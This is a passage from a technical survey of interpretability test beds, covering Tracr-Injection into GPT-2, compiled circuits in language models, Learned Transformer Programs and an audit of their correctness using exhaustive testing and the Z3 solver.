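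An interchange intervention on the intermediate variables could distinguish the two. For example, the base could be `[(])` and the source `[(](`, which ends with two round brackets still open. The experimenter would copy only the values along the directions for the round-bracket difference from the source into the base, before the layer that combines the differences. The answer would change from "yes" to "no" if GPT-2 follows the program, and would stay "yes" if it decides by another route. Vergara-Browne and Soto did not run this test.

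The paper proposes injected models as a ground truth for automatic circuit discovery, but the training doesn't provide one because it leaves open which head or MLP computes each variable. It only ties each variable to directions in the residual stream after each layer. InterpBench assigns each variable to a head or MLP before training begins.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A program works on any input within its limits, but a network that has only learned to imitate it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore tested each model in three new settings. The compiled program would solve some of these perfectly, but it was not compiled to handle the others.

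| Task | Test | Would the program pass? | Tracr-Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | Last bracket removed from a correct string | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Triple length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | A new kind of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting | Only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
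| Counting | Triple length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Addition | Carries through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They expected the injected models to generalise to some extent where the program would, and to fail elsewhere. Instead, performance depends on the task. The Shuffle-Dyck model does well in all three of its settings, and the other two do badly in all of theirs.

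The compiled programs would also fail at triple length in counting and on four-digit sums, so the model's failures there are not evidence against the injection. Its failures on inputs that the programs can handle are more serious. The counting program detects only x's, so replacing the y's with z's doesn't affect it, but the model's accuracy drops from 99.2% to 4.6%. The model's method of counting x's therefore depends on the other letters being y's. Likewise, the addition program handles sums like 299 + 1 as easily as any others, but the model gets fewer than half of them right.

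These results don't show where the computation fails. The model might fail to encode a z properly and then carry out the remaining steps correctly, or it might never have counted the way the program does. Decoding the variables on the failed examples would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the program does not predict the model's answers once a single irrelevant letter changes. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model may stop representing the program's variables on inputs "radically outside" the training distribution, but swapping one filler letter for another is a small change.

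Shuffle-Dyck is the best case for the method. Strings with the last bracket removed are a demanding test because they are so nearly balanced, and plain fine-tuning accepted a quarter of them. The injected model had evidently learned a stricter rule. But its success on the new kind of bracket, `<>`, cannot come from the program alone, which has no counter for angle brackets. GPT-2 may have extended the procedure to them, or it may use a more general rule for brackets that happens to agree with the program on the training data. (The triple-length test is less clear-cut. The program accepts up to 90 tokens, so some of those strings would fit.)

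Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that some RASP programs may be inherently harder for a transformer to learn than others. They hope that distilling the causal structure of the compiled network, as well as its activations, would make generalisation less dependent on the task.

### Training on interventions instead

Geiger and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of training in 2022, on their task with four handwritten digits. The test data placed certain digits in corners of the grid where they never appeared in the training data. A network trained to make each digit's value decodable from its activations, which is similar to training with the algorithm loss, got 99.6% of the training examples right but none of the test examples. Interchange intervention training reached 93.9% on the test data, and combining the two methods reached 96.0%.

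But the result depended heavily on how they swapped activations. Their successful version also moved activations from one corner to another, which exposed each corner to digits it had never contained. With swaps only between matching corners, test accuracy was 0.09%. Adding interventions to Tracr-Injection would therefore not necessarily fix the counting model unless the swaps covered the kind of variation it fails on.

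Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found a similar gap in language models trained to report their own internal signals, such as one neuron's activation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the natural values well. When they replaced the activation with another value, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers, so the models must have been inferring the activation from something correlated with it. Adding replaced values to the training removed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The improvement did not extend to neurons or layers absent from training.

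### Compiling into a language model without distillation

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) avoids the uncertainty by calculating the weights of an arithmetic circuit instead of having the language model learn the algorithm. Sah then adds these weights to an already trained language model, in extra dimensions of the residual stream that the original weights do not read.

Unlike a Tracr model, such a circuit has to handle normalisation, whose unknown scaling factor $\lambda$ varies from token to token. Sah stores a known reference value $r$ next to each number $x$. Normalisation turns the pair into $(\lambda r, \lambda x)$, and the circuit computes the ratio $x/r$, in which $\lambda$ cancels.

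On sums, differences and products of numbers with up to six digits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B improved from 15.7% to 97.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B from 47.3% to 99.5%. Perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places. When Sah instead cleared room for the circuit inside Granite's existing 2,560 dimensions, without retraining, perplexity rose from 14 to more than 1,700. Tracr-Injection fits its variables into GPT-2's existing dimensions with hardly any such damage, but this requires training the whole model.

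In Sah's models, the mechanism is known because a compiler put it there, and the circuit never switched on across 11,134 prompts outside its scope. This separation from the rest of the model makes the models less realistic as test cases, since a tool only has to find a self-contained calculator in its own dimensions. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) goes further and compiles an entire story-writing network into 40 layers placed in front of a small Qwen model. The two share no learned parameters, and a signal mutes Qwen's own layers while the story-writing network writes. That network's arithmetic is known exactly, but it learned its weights from data, so nobody has a human-written program that explains how it chooses the next letter.

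*Compiling to transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, combines compiling with training. Programs in its language, Cajal, can contain gaps that gradient descent fills after compilation. In one experiment, a program that reverses a sequence under a certain condition was compiled into an attention head, and the rest of the transformer learned to use it. A model built this way has only a partial ground truth, since the compiled part is known but an interpretability method has to work out the rest.

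## Transformers trained to convert into Python programs

Most of the models described so far start from a mechanism that a person wrote down, and the difficulty is getting a realistic network to follow it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained transformers on examples of a task, with no program to imitate. They restricted the weights so heavily that any trained model corresponds to Python code, and a fixed procedure converts the weights into that code. They call such a model a Transformer Program.

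The mechanism is known exactly, as it is in a compiled transformer, but it was found by optimisation, so it may be one that no programmer would write.

### A stream of named variables

The first constraint concerns the residual stream. In the basic model, the stream holds a list of categorical variables, each with the same number of possible values, $k$, and each stored as a one-hot code in $k$ dimensions of its own. At the start there are two variables, the token and its position. Every attention head writes exactly one new variable. It does so by concatenation, which means that the head's output goes on the end of the vector instead of being added to what is already there. (Adding would give the same result if the stream had reserved empty dimensions for the output from the start, as Tracr does.)

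The width follows by counting. The two input variables take up $2k$ dimensions. A layer with $H$ heads appends $H$ variables, so the width is $(2 + H)k$ after one layer and

$$(2 + L \times H) \times k$$

after $L$ layers. A model with two layers, one head per layer and ten values per variable ends with $(2 + 2) \times 10 = 40$ dimensions.

No head can overwrite or interfere with a variable that another head has written. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez et al., 2024) points out that Tracr uses the same arrangement, with one orthogonal subspace per variable.

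### What a head can read and match

An attention head uses three variables. The query is a variable at the position that is attending, the key is the variable it is compared with at the other positions, and the value is what the head copies. In an ordinary transformer each of these can be any linear mixture of the whole stream. In a Transformer Program each is a single named variable, which the head selects with a gate. If the stream holds $m$ variables, a gate is a list of $m$ numbers $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The matrix that reads the stream is then

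$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_1 I_k \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I_k \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I_k$ is the $k \times k$ identity matrix. Multiplying the stream by $W$ copies out the chosen variable and discards everything else.

The head also needs a rule for which keys match which queries. This is the predicate matrix, a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row, so each query value has exactly one matching key value. The attention scores are

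$$S = (xW_Q)\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^T.$$

Because the codes are one-hot, each score is just an entry of the table: 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (Friedman and colleagues call the mapping one-to-one, but several query values may share a key value, and in their own examples some do.)

Finally, the head attends to a single position. If it averaged over two positions that held the tokens a and b, it would write a vector with ½ in two places, which is not the code of any token. When several positions match, the head attends to the closest one, and to its own position only if no other position matches. When none matches, it attends to the first token, bos.

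One head with $m$ variables to choose from therefore has $m^3$ possible settings of its gates and $k^k$ possible predicate matrices. The first head of the small model above has $2^3 \times 10^{10}$, or 80 billion, combinations, and the two heads together have about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Each combination is a different program, and there are far too many to try one by one, so the search needs gradients.

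### Counting heads and lookup tables

A head that copies one value cannot count. Friedman and colleagues therefore added a second kind of head, which starts from a numerical variable equal to 1 at every position. It uses gates and a predicate matrix as before, but it sums the values at all matching positions instead of choosing one:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j.$$

If every $v_j$ is 1, the output is the number of matches, which is what `selector_width` computes. Tracr needs a head and an MLP for this. An ordinary attention head averages values and cannot sum them, so the counting head is an addition to the architecture, though a standard transformer could reproduce it with a head followed by an MLP. The counting head outputs whole numbers within a known range. On inputs of up to eight tokens, a first-layer count is at most 8, and a second-layer head that sums such counts outputs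 at most 64.

Each MLP reads two variables and writes one categorical variable. It is a small ordinary network with unrestricted weights, which don't need to be interpreted because the converter replaces the MLP with a lookup table. Two categorical inputs have only $k^2$ possible pairs of values, or 64 when $k$ is 8, so the converter runs the MLP on every pair and records the outputs in the table. It does the same for MLPs that read counts, since their range is also finite.

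A program that Friedman and colleagues obtained for strings of round and curly brackets shows how these parts combine. A head in the first layer copies the previous token to each position. An MLP reads the current and previous tokens and returns 13 if a closing bracket of the wrong kind directly follows an opening bracket. In the second layer, another head attends to positions with a 13, which passes information about the error to later positions. The number 13 is an arbitrary label, so a reader has to work out its meaning from the lookup table.

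The additions widen the model, since each counting head appends one number and each MLP appends $k$ dimensions. The best model for sorting lists of at most eight tokens uses $k = 8$ and has three layers, each with four copying heads, four counting heads and four MLPs. It ends with 26 categorical variables and 13 numerical ones, or $26 \times 8 + 13 = 221$ dimensions.

The last step is an ordinary linear classifier, which is continuous rather than discrete. It gives every value of every variable a real-valued weight for each possible answer, adds up each answer's weights for the values the variables take, and returns the answer with the highest total. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. The Python code covers the feature extractor, and the classifier is a table of numbers that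 accompanies the code.

### Training over discrete choices

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but a gate that reads either the token or the position cannot switch gradually between them. Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities instead. Each gate has $m$ trainable numbers that determine how likely it is to select each variable, and each row of the predicate matrix has $k$ trainable numbers that determine how likely it is to select each key value. Together they define a probability distribution over programs, and training minimises the average cross-entropy of programs drawn from it. This objective favours settling on a single program, because the average is lowest when all the probability is on the best one.

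Drawing a program at random still involves a jump from one option to another. To smooth it, they use a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Suppose that option $i$ has probability $p_i$. Draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each option and turn it into the noise term $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The option with the largest value of $\log p_i + g_i$ is then option $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. So far this is only an unusual way to draw a random option, but all the randomness is now in the noise, and the one remaining jump is the step that picks the largest value. Jang and colleagues replace this step with a softmax:

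$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a set of weights that add up to one, and they change smoothly with the probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close they come to a definite choice. Take a gate with two options, and suppose that after adding the noise, the first leads the second by 0.5:

| Temperature | Weight of the first option | Weight of the second option |
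|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At a temperature of 3, the head reads a blend of both variables, and the gradient shows which one it would be better to read more of. At 0.01, it reads almost entirely one of them. Jang and colleagues explain that lowering the temperature makes samples closer to discrete but makes gradients vary much more from one draw to the next. They recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero.

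For the Transformer Programs, the temperature fell from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, by the same factor at every step. It dropped about 2.3% per pass and was roughly 0.17 halfway through training. Friedman and colleagues applied the same smoothing to the choice of a single position to attend to. Each small model took five to fifteen minutes to train on one graphics card.

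To extract a program, they take the most probable option for every gate and every row, and switch to attention at exactly one position. The converter then writes each predicate matrix as a function with a branch for each query value, and writes each MLP as a lookup table. It also merges branches with the same result, removes code that can never run, and replaces numerical codes with the tokens they stand for where it can trace them.

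The Python program computes the same thing as the discrete network, but both can differ from the smoothed network used in training. If a gate ends training with probabilities of 60% and 40%, extraction discards the second option, which later layers may have relied on. This can lower accuracy, an effect Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) later measured in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. The 2023 accuracies are for the discrete models.

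### A two-head program, traced

The smallest example is the model with 40 dimensions. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in a1b2b2a. If the last letter has occurred before, the model must return the number that followed it, here 1. Otherwise it must return "unknown". The task uses four letters and four numbers. The model has no MLPs, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues trained five such models from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest test loss, which made no errors on held-out sequences.

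Leaving out the definitions of the two predicates, the extracted program amounts to this:

```
attn_1 = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, predicate_1), tokens)
attn_2 = aggregate(select_closest(attn_1, tokens, predicate_2), tokens)
```

The first argument of `select_closest` is the key and the second is the query. The first head thus compares positions with positions and copies a token. Friedman and colleagues print its predicate in full, and it fits in two rows:

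| Position of the query | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching position | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

From position 1 to position 8, the head copies the previous token. The second head takes the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. Its predicate matches each letter with itself, so an a attends to a position whose previous token was an a, and copies the token there. Numbers match a filler value that never occurs, so they default to bos. On a1b2b2a, with bos in front:

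| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | bos | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head | bos | bos | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Position the second head attends to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Output of the second head | bos | bos | bos | bos | bos | 2 | bos | 1 |

At position 7, the second head attends to an earlier position with an a in the third row, position 2, and copies the 1 stored there, which is the right answer. The first b, at position 3, has no earlier match, so the head returns bos, which the classifier can turn into "unknown".

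At position 9, the first head mistakenly copies bos instead of the token at position 8. This is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter, the token before a letter is always a number, and no query in the second head matches a number. A description such as "this head copies the previous token" would leave out this exception, but readers can find it in the code.

This pair of heads is also evidence that the model is realistic in one respect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinarily trained transformers in 2021 and named it the induction head. Here, training produced it under much tighter constraints, without a program to copy.

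### Results on small algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues next trained models on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight, or 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks. Each task had 16,000 examples for training, 2,000 for choosing the best model and 2,000 for testing it. They tried several numbers of layers, heads and MLPs, with five random starts for each combination.

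| Task | Output for each position | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The token at the opposite end | 99.79% | 713 |
| Histogram | How often this token occurs | 100.0% | 160 |
| Double histogram | How many different tokens occur as often as this one | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sort | The token that belongs here in order | 99.83% | 635 |
| Most frequent | The next token in order of frequency | 75.69% | 666 |
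| Dyck-1 | Whether the brackets so far are balanced, incomplete or invalid | 99.30% | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two kinds of bracket | 99.09% | 733 |

Five of the seven exceed 99%. These figures are per-token accuracies, so an eight-token answer with one mistake still scores 87.5%, and the share of completely correct answers can be much lower.

The line counts include library functions but exclude redundant code that the converter removed. Before this removal, the Dyck-1 program had 9,975 lines. The histogram program takes one line in RASP: `selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))`. The learned version is longer partly because the converter writes a separate branch for each value a token can take.

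When the models had no counting heads, accuracy fell to 83.20% on the histogram task, 55.89% on the double histogram and 64.13% on the most frequent tokens. Accuracy on the two bracket tasks did not fall, at 99.43% and 99.17%, although the natural way to check brackets is to count the unmatched ones. On strings of 16 brackets, training evidently finds another method that is almost always right.

Friedman and colleagues also trained standard transformers on these tasks. The standard models did better on all but the two histogram tasks, where a built-in counting head is an obvious advantage. When the maximum length and vocabulary size both rose to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the Transformer Programs got worse much faster. In the hardest setting, they were more than 50 percentage points behind. The paper's abstract describes Transformer Programs as on par with standard transformers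 of comparable size, which fits the language tasks below better than these tasks.

### Names in news articles

Named entity recognition means marking the words in a sentence that belong to the name of a person, place, organisation or other entity. Friedman and colleagues used a standard collection of Reuters articles with about 14,000 training sentences and a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words. They gave each word four variables with 32 values each, because a one-hot code for every word would have made the variables far too large. Training decides which words share a value.

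The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked entities that are correct) with recall (the share of real entities that the model finds).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The Transformer Program beats the baseline that ignores context, so its attention heads must contribute something. It beats the standard transformer through better recall, but that model is not a very strong baseline. It was also small, and it learned the task from these sentences alone, apart from word vectors pretrained on other text.

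To see how the program distinguishes places from organisations, Friedman and colleagues looked for the variables whose classifier weights differ most between the two labels. Many of these describe the word itself. One comes from a head that copies the last of the four word variables from the previous position. A copied value of 3 makes a place more likely, which makes sense because that value covers prepositions such as "at" and "In", though it also covers "Saturday" and "match". Another value of the same variable groups Australia, France, Spain and England, and another groups "up", "no" and "newsroom". The code shows exactly which value a head copies, but only some of the values match a category a person would recognise.

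On four text classification tasks, Transformer Programs came within three percentage points of standard transformers and were slightly ahead on two. Those two tasks, judging film reviews and telling subjective sentences from objective ones, are weak tests of a transformer, since a classifier that ignored word order did about as well as either model. Sorting questions by topic is more informative, because that classifier scored 74.8%, compared with 85.6% for the Transformer Program and 88.6% for the standard transformer.

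### How a learned program sorts

Friedman and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller sorting model, with two layers and four heads per layer, which still exceeded 99% accuracy. Its program has about 300 lines, not counting the classifier weights. The learned program combines many rough rules rather than counting smaller tokens, as the human-written method does.

One head in the first layer uses its own position as the query and the tokens as keys:

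| Position in the output | 0 | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token the head searches for | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The tokens run from 0 to 4, and position 0 holds bos. If the list contains a 1, the head copies it to positions 1 and 2, and the classifier raises the score of the answer 1 there. It does the same with 4 at positions 3 to 6. In a short random list this is a reasonable guess, since a 1 usually belongs near the front and a 4 near the back. But in the list 1, 0, 0, 0, the 1 belongs in fourth place, so the head raises the score of a wrong answer at positions 1 and 2, and other variables have to outweigh it.

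Some of the rules are less crude. Friedman and colleagues stepped through the program in an ordinary Python debugger and found a pair of heads in successive layers that moves tokens from early positions to later ones and from late positions to earlier ones. They describe the solutions overall as a mixture of brittle heuristics and sensible strategies.

The constraints themselves steer training away from the textbook method. Counting smaller tokens requires a head in which a 4 matches 3, 2, 1 and 0 all at once, and the predicate matrix allows only one match per query value. With five possible tokens, a program would need four counting heads, one for each possible difference between two tokens, plus MLPs to add up their outputs two at a time. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several matches per query value in preliminary experiments. Accuracy was similar, but the programs were harder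 to understand, so they kept the restriction. (Later designs have revised several of these choices.)

### Optimisation as the bottleneck

When a Transformer Program fails at a task, either no program of that form can solve it or training did not find one that does. Friedman and colleagues think the failures are mainly due to training, because they can write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of the tasks.

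They examined this for reversing strings of up to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. Two layers with one head each are enough. The first head copies the position of the end-of-sequence token, which gives the length. The MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head fetches the token at the resulting position. This method works for strings of any length. For each combination of components they tested, they set the starting values of those components to match this solution, left the rest random, and trained the whole model three times. The internal weights of the MLP and the classifier always started out random.

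| Component with a random start | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| All of them | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| None | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Gates of the first head | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Predicate of the first head | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Choice of inputs to the MLP | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Gates of the second head | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| Predicate of the second head | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |

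Training from scratch never came close. With the attention heads already in place, the model learned the subtraction easily, even when it also had to discover which variables to subtract. Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one component of either head starts out random, and suggest that attention is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because runs with a random predicate in the first head did nearly as well as runs with everything in place, but the other three attention components fit it. A plausible reason for the failures is that the parts are useful only in combination. A second head that fetches from the right position doesn't help until the earlier layers supply that position, and training won't lead those layers to supply it until a later head uses it.

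So the architecture is not the obstacle for reversal. The argument is weaker for tasks whose human-written programs depend on comparisons such as "less than", which this architecture can express only indirectly. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their modules may be less expressive than a standard transformer, and that attending to a single position is a known restriction.

### A learned algorithm in an orderly network

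A Transformer Program's representation is no more realistic than a compiled transformer's. Its variables line up with the axes, and it has hard attention, no superposition and no layer normalisation. Its width also grows with every head, whereas a trained transformer keeps the same width throughout. A Transformer Program with as many heads as GPT-2-large (20 in each of 36 layers) would need $(2 + 720) \times 32 = 23{,}104$ dimensions by the formula for the basic model, even with only 32 values per variable, compared with 1,280 in GPT-2-large.

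The algorithm is more realistic in that it was learned from data. The sorting program doesn't divide cleanly into steps, and its answers come from many partial rules that sometimes disagree. It also has nothing like the idle layers of a Tracr model. Each copying head always attends somewhere and writes something, so a circuit-finding tool has to establish which outputs matter. Its findings can be checked against the gates and classifier weights, which show whether anything reads a given variable.

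But an ordinary transformer would not necessarily learn the same algorithm as one trained to convert into a program. Each query value can match only one key value, which rules out some algorithms, and the built-in counting heads favour others. Friedman and colleagues compared the two kinds of model by accuracy, which is little evidence of whether they work alike. The induction heads are the only clear case of a mechanism that both use.

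Learned programs give tests of interpretability methods a ground truth as exact as a compiler's, because the code is the model in another notation. With frac_prevs, a researcher can check whether a tool has recovered a three-line program whose purpose was known in advance. With the learned sorting program, it is easy to check a tool's claim about what a particular head reads and copies. It is much harder to check a claim about how the model sorts, since nobody wrote down a method and the 300 lines do not contain one overall method. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the more complex programs as collections of features that each make sense individually.

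## Checking whether the learned programs are correct and understandable

A Transformer Program comes with code, so anyone can run it, step through it and see which variable each head reads. But the code may give wrong answers, and readers may be unable to explain how it works even when they have all of it. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published an audit that tests learned programs for both problems. They trained 2,160 models and traced a few of them line by line.

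Lee and colleagues built on an earlier reproduction of the 2023 work. In that reproduction, *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues tried a wider range of model sizes and added two tasks to the original seven: adding two numbers of one or two digits, and the same sums with a letter in front of each digit to mark its place. Lee and colleagues first fixed two faults in the addition data, where each answer was a single token and the second number never had two digits. They then trained 48 configurations, with one to four layers, 2 to 16 heads per layer and 2 to 8 MLPs per layer, each from five random starts on each of the nine tasks.

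### Scoring the whole answer

Both earlier studies reported token accuracy. Lee and colleagues also report whole-answer accuracy, which counts an output as correct only if every scored position is right. If a model gets each of seven positions right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 70% of its answers are entirely correct.

These are the scores of the best model for each task:

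| Task | Token accuracy | Whole-answer accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00 |
| Sort | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | 0.17 |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 0.96 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% | 1.29 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% | 3.60 |
| Addition with letters | 91.52% | 39.66% | 51.86 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 66.44 |
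| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 72.39 |

(Frequency ranking is the task that Friedman and colleagues call "most frequent". The model has to list each distinct value once, the commonest first, and settle ties by first appearance.)

The token scores for ranking and addition are inflated for a second reason. The output has as many positions as the input, and the scorer also counts the filler that follows a short answer. With bos, the sum 19 + 22 takes up six positions. The answer, 41, takes up two of the five scored positions, and filler takes up the other three. A model that had learned only where answers end would score 60% on this example.

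Most models did worse than the ones in the table. On the double histogram, whole-answer accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across five random starts, and three of the five addition models got no answer entirely right.

### A perfect test score and a wrong answer

In the histogram task, the input is a list of one to seven values between 0 and 5, and the model must count how often each value occurs. One program got every answer in its test set right, but when given seven copies of 4, it returns six at every position instead of seven.

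The error is visible in the code. A counting head matches each 4 with every other 4, adds one for each match and correctly arrives at seven. But the classifier's weight table has columns only for the answers 1 to 6, so the program cannot return seven.

The columns come from the training data, which contained no list of seven equal values. Only one in 46,656 random lists of length seven has all its values equal, so a random set of 20,000 examples will more likely than not contain none. A smaller test set drawn in the same way will almost certainly miss the problem too.

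Lee and colleagues also tested a second histogram model, with the same configuration but a different random start, on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42. Six of those inputs were the lists of seven equal values, and the other 36 contained a value that occurred six times, although six was among the available answers. A model with so few errors would pass a random test of 2,000 inputs about 78% of the time.

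To fix the fault, Lee and colleagues changed the training data so that 45% of the examples came from a generator that favours repeated values, then retrained the whole model from five random starts. All five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values from this vocabulary. This check is as conclusive as a proof for those lists, but it does not show whether the models are correct on longer ones.

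The same remedy made sorting worse. After ordinary training, each model made between 4 and 20 errors on the 19,530 possible inputs, with an average of 11. Adding training lists with many repeated values corrected the errors on lists of six identical values but raised the average to 48. Further analysis suggested that the added lists had displaced other inputs needed for training. Lee and colleagues tried six mixtures of training data with five random starts each, and one of the 30 models made no errors. The method was still unreliable, because the same random start gave 14 errors when they changed the mixture again.

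Addition improved the most. Lee and colleagues used more examples and made over half of them sums of two two-digit numbers, which raised whole-answer accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%. A larger model later reached 76.30%.

### The network in training and the extracted program

Extraction replaces the soft choices used in training with discrete ones, which can change the answers. Lee and colleagues therefore test the soft network, its discrete version and the Python program separately.

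In one addition model, the extracted program was much less accurate than the soft network. At epoch 71 of 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the soft network got 90.50% of answers entirely right, while the program extracted from the same weights got 14.16% right on 5,000 examples. The scoring rules do not explain the drop, because the program had the easier test. Its scorer checked only the digits, while the network's also required the filler to be right.

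The timing probably does. Under the standard schedule, the temperature would still have been about 1.3 at epoch 71. At that temperature, many gates could still blend variables, and later layers may have relied on the blends.

Training for longer gradually sharpens the choices, but it can also reduce accuracy. By epoch 500, the same model's whole-answer accuracy had fallen to 56.12%. In a separate experiment on the double histogram, five soft networks all peaked above 99.89%, but their final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

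If a researcher tested an interpretability tool on a soft network by comparing its results with the extracted code, the reference answers could therefore be wrong. The published accuracies also need careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues reported a whole-answer accuracy of 57.60% after retraining the frequency-ranking model on more ties, but this score is for the soft network, on a test set that also contained more ties.

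The problem also affects logic gate networks, in which each neuron must end up as one of 16 logical operations. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates the loss caused by conversion from the loss caused by imperfect training. It adds that choosing the most probable gate for every neuron may not give the best discrete network, even when conversion causes no loss. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a way to make training more like final use. Each neuron uses a single gate when the network computes its output, and training uses the soft version only to calculate gradients. This might also help Transformer Programs, which already use the same Gumbel-Softmax method to smooth their choices.

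### Searching for errors with a solver

Testing every input is feasible only when there are few of them. The alternative is a solver such as Z3, which takes a set of logical constraints and looks for values that satisfy them all. An existing tool translates the discrete network's operations and classifier weights into constraints. It then adds the constraint that the output breaks the rules of the task, and uses Z3 to search for an input of a given length that satisfies all of them.

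If Z3 finds such an input, Lee and colleagues run the Python program on it to confirm that the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, they exclude that input and search again, up to twenty times. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for that length, as long as the constraints accurately describe both the program and the task. The constraints for frequency ranking did not cover the order of tied values, so such a proof would not have shown that the frequency-ranking program was correct.

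Z3's running time rises steeply with input length. For the double histogram, it took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to check inputs of six values plus bos. With seven values, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs and found no errors. There are only 46,656 inputs with six values, so the solver had checked the equivalent of about eight per second. On a domain this small, it has little advantage over trying every input. It matters more for Dyck-2, where there are about a billion strings of 15 brackets. The solver found an error in one Dyck-2 model but hit its time limit on a deeper one.

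The next table gives results for the models that Lee and colleagues selected after changing the training. The examples are errors they confirmed, but not always the shortest.

| Task | Whole-answer accuracy on samples | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | No errors on up to seven values |
| Double histogram | 100.00% | No errors on up to seven values |
| Sort | 100.00% | No errors on up to six values |
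| Reverse | 99.79% | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 |
| Dyck-1 | 98.60% | Errors on strings of 15 brackets |
| Dyck-2 | 96.50% | Errors on strings of 15 brackets |
| Addition with letters | 84.22% | 9 + 99 = 107 |
| Addition | 76.30% | 19 + 22 = 31 |
| Frequency ranking | 57.60% | Errors on lists of two values |

The clean result for the double histogram does not cover everything that model trained on, since its training data included lists of eight values.

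A faster solver would help, but any solver has limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. The paper proves that no algorithm can always answer this question for the idealised transformers that theorists usually consider. With fixed-precision arithmetic, an algorithm can always answer it, but in some cases the time needed grows exponentially.

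Some simpler programs can be proved correct for inputs of every length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a counting-based relative of RASP. Their Dyck-1 program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, flags any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts the string if there are no flags and the final counts are equal. They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, where each count becomes a variable that is updated with every new token. An existing checker can then analyze a single update rather than whole strings.

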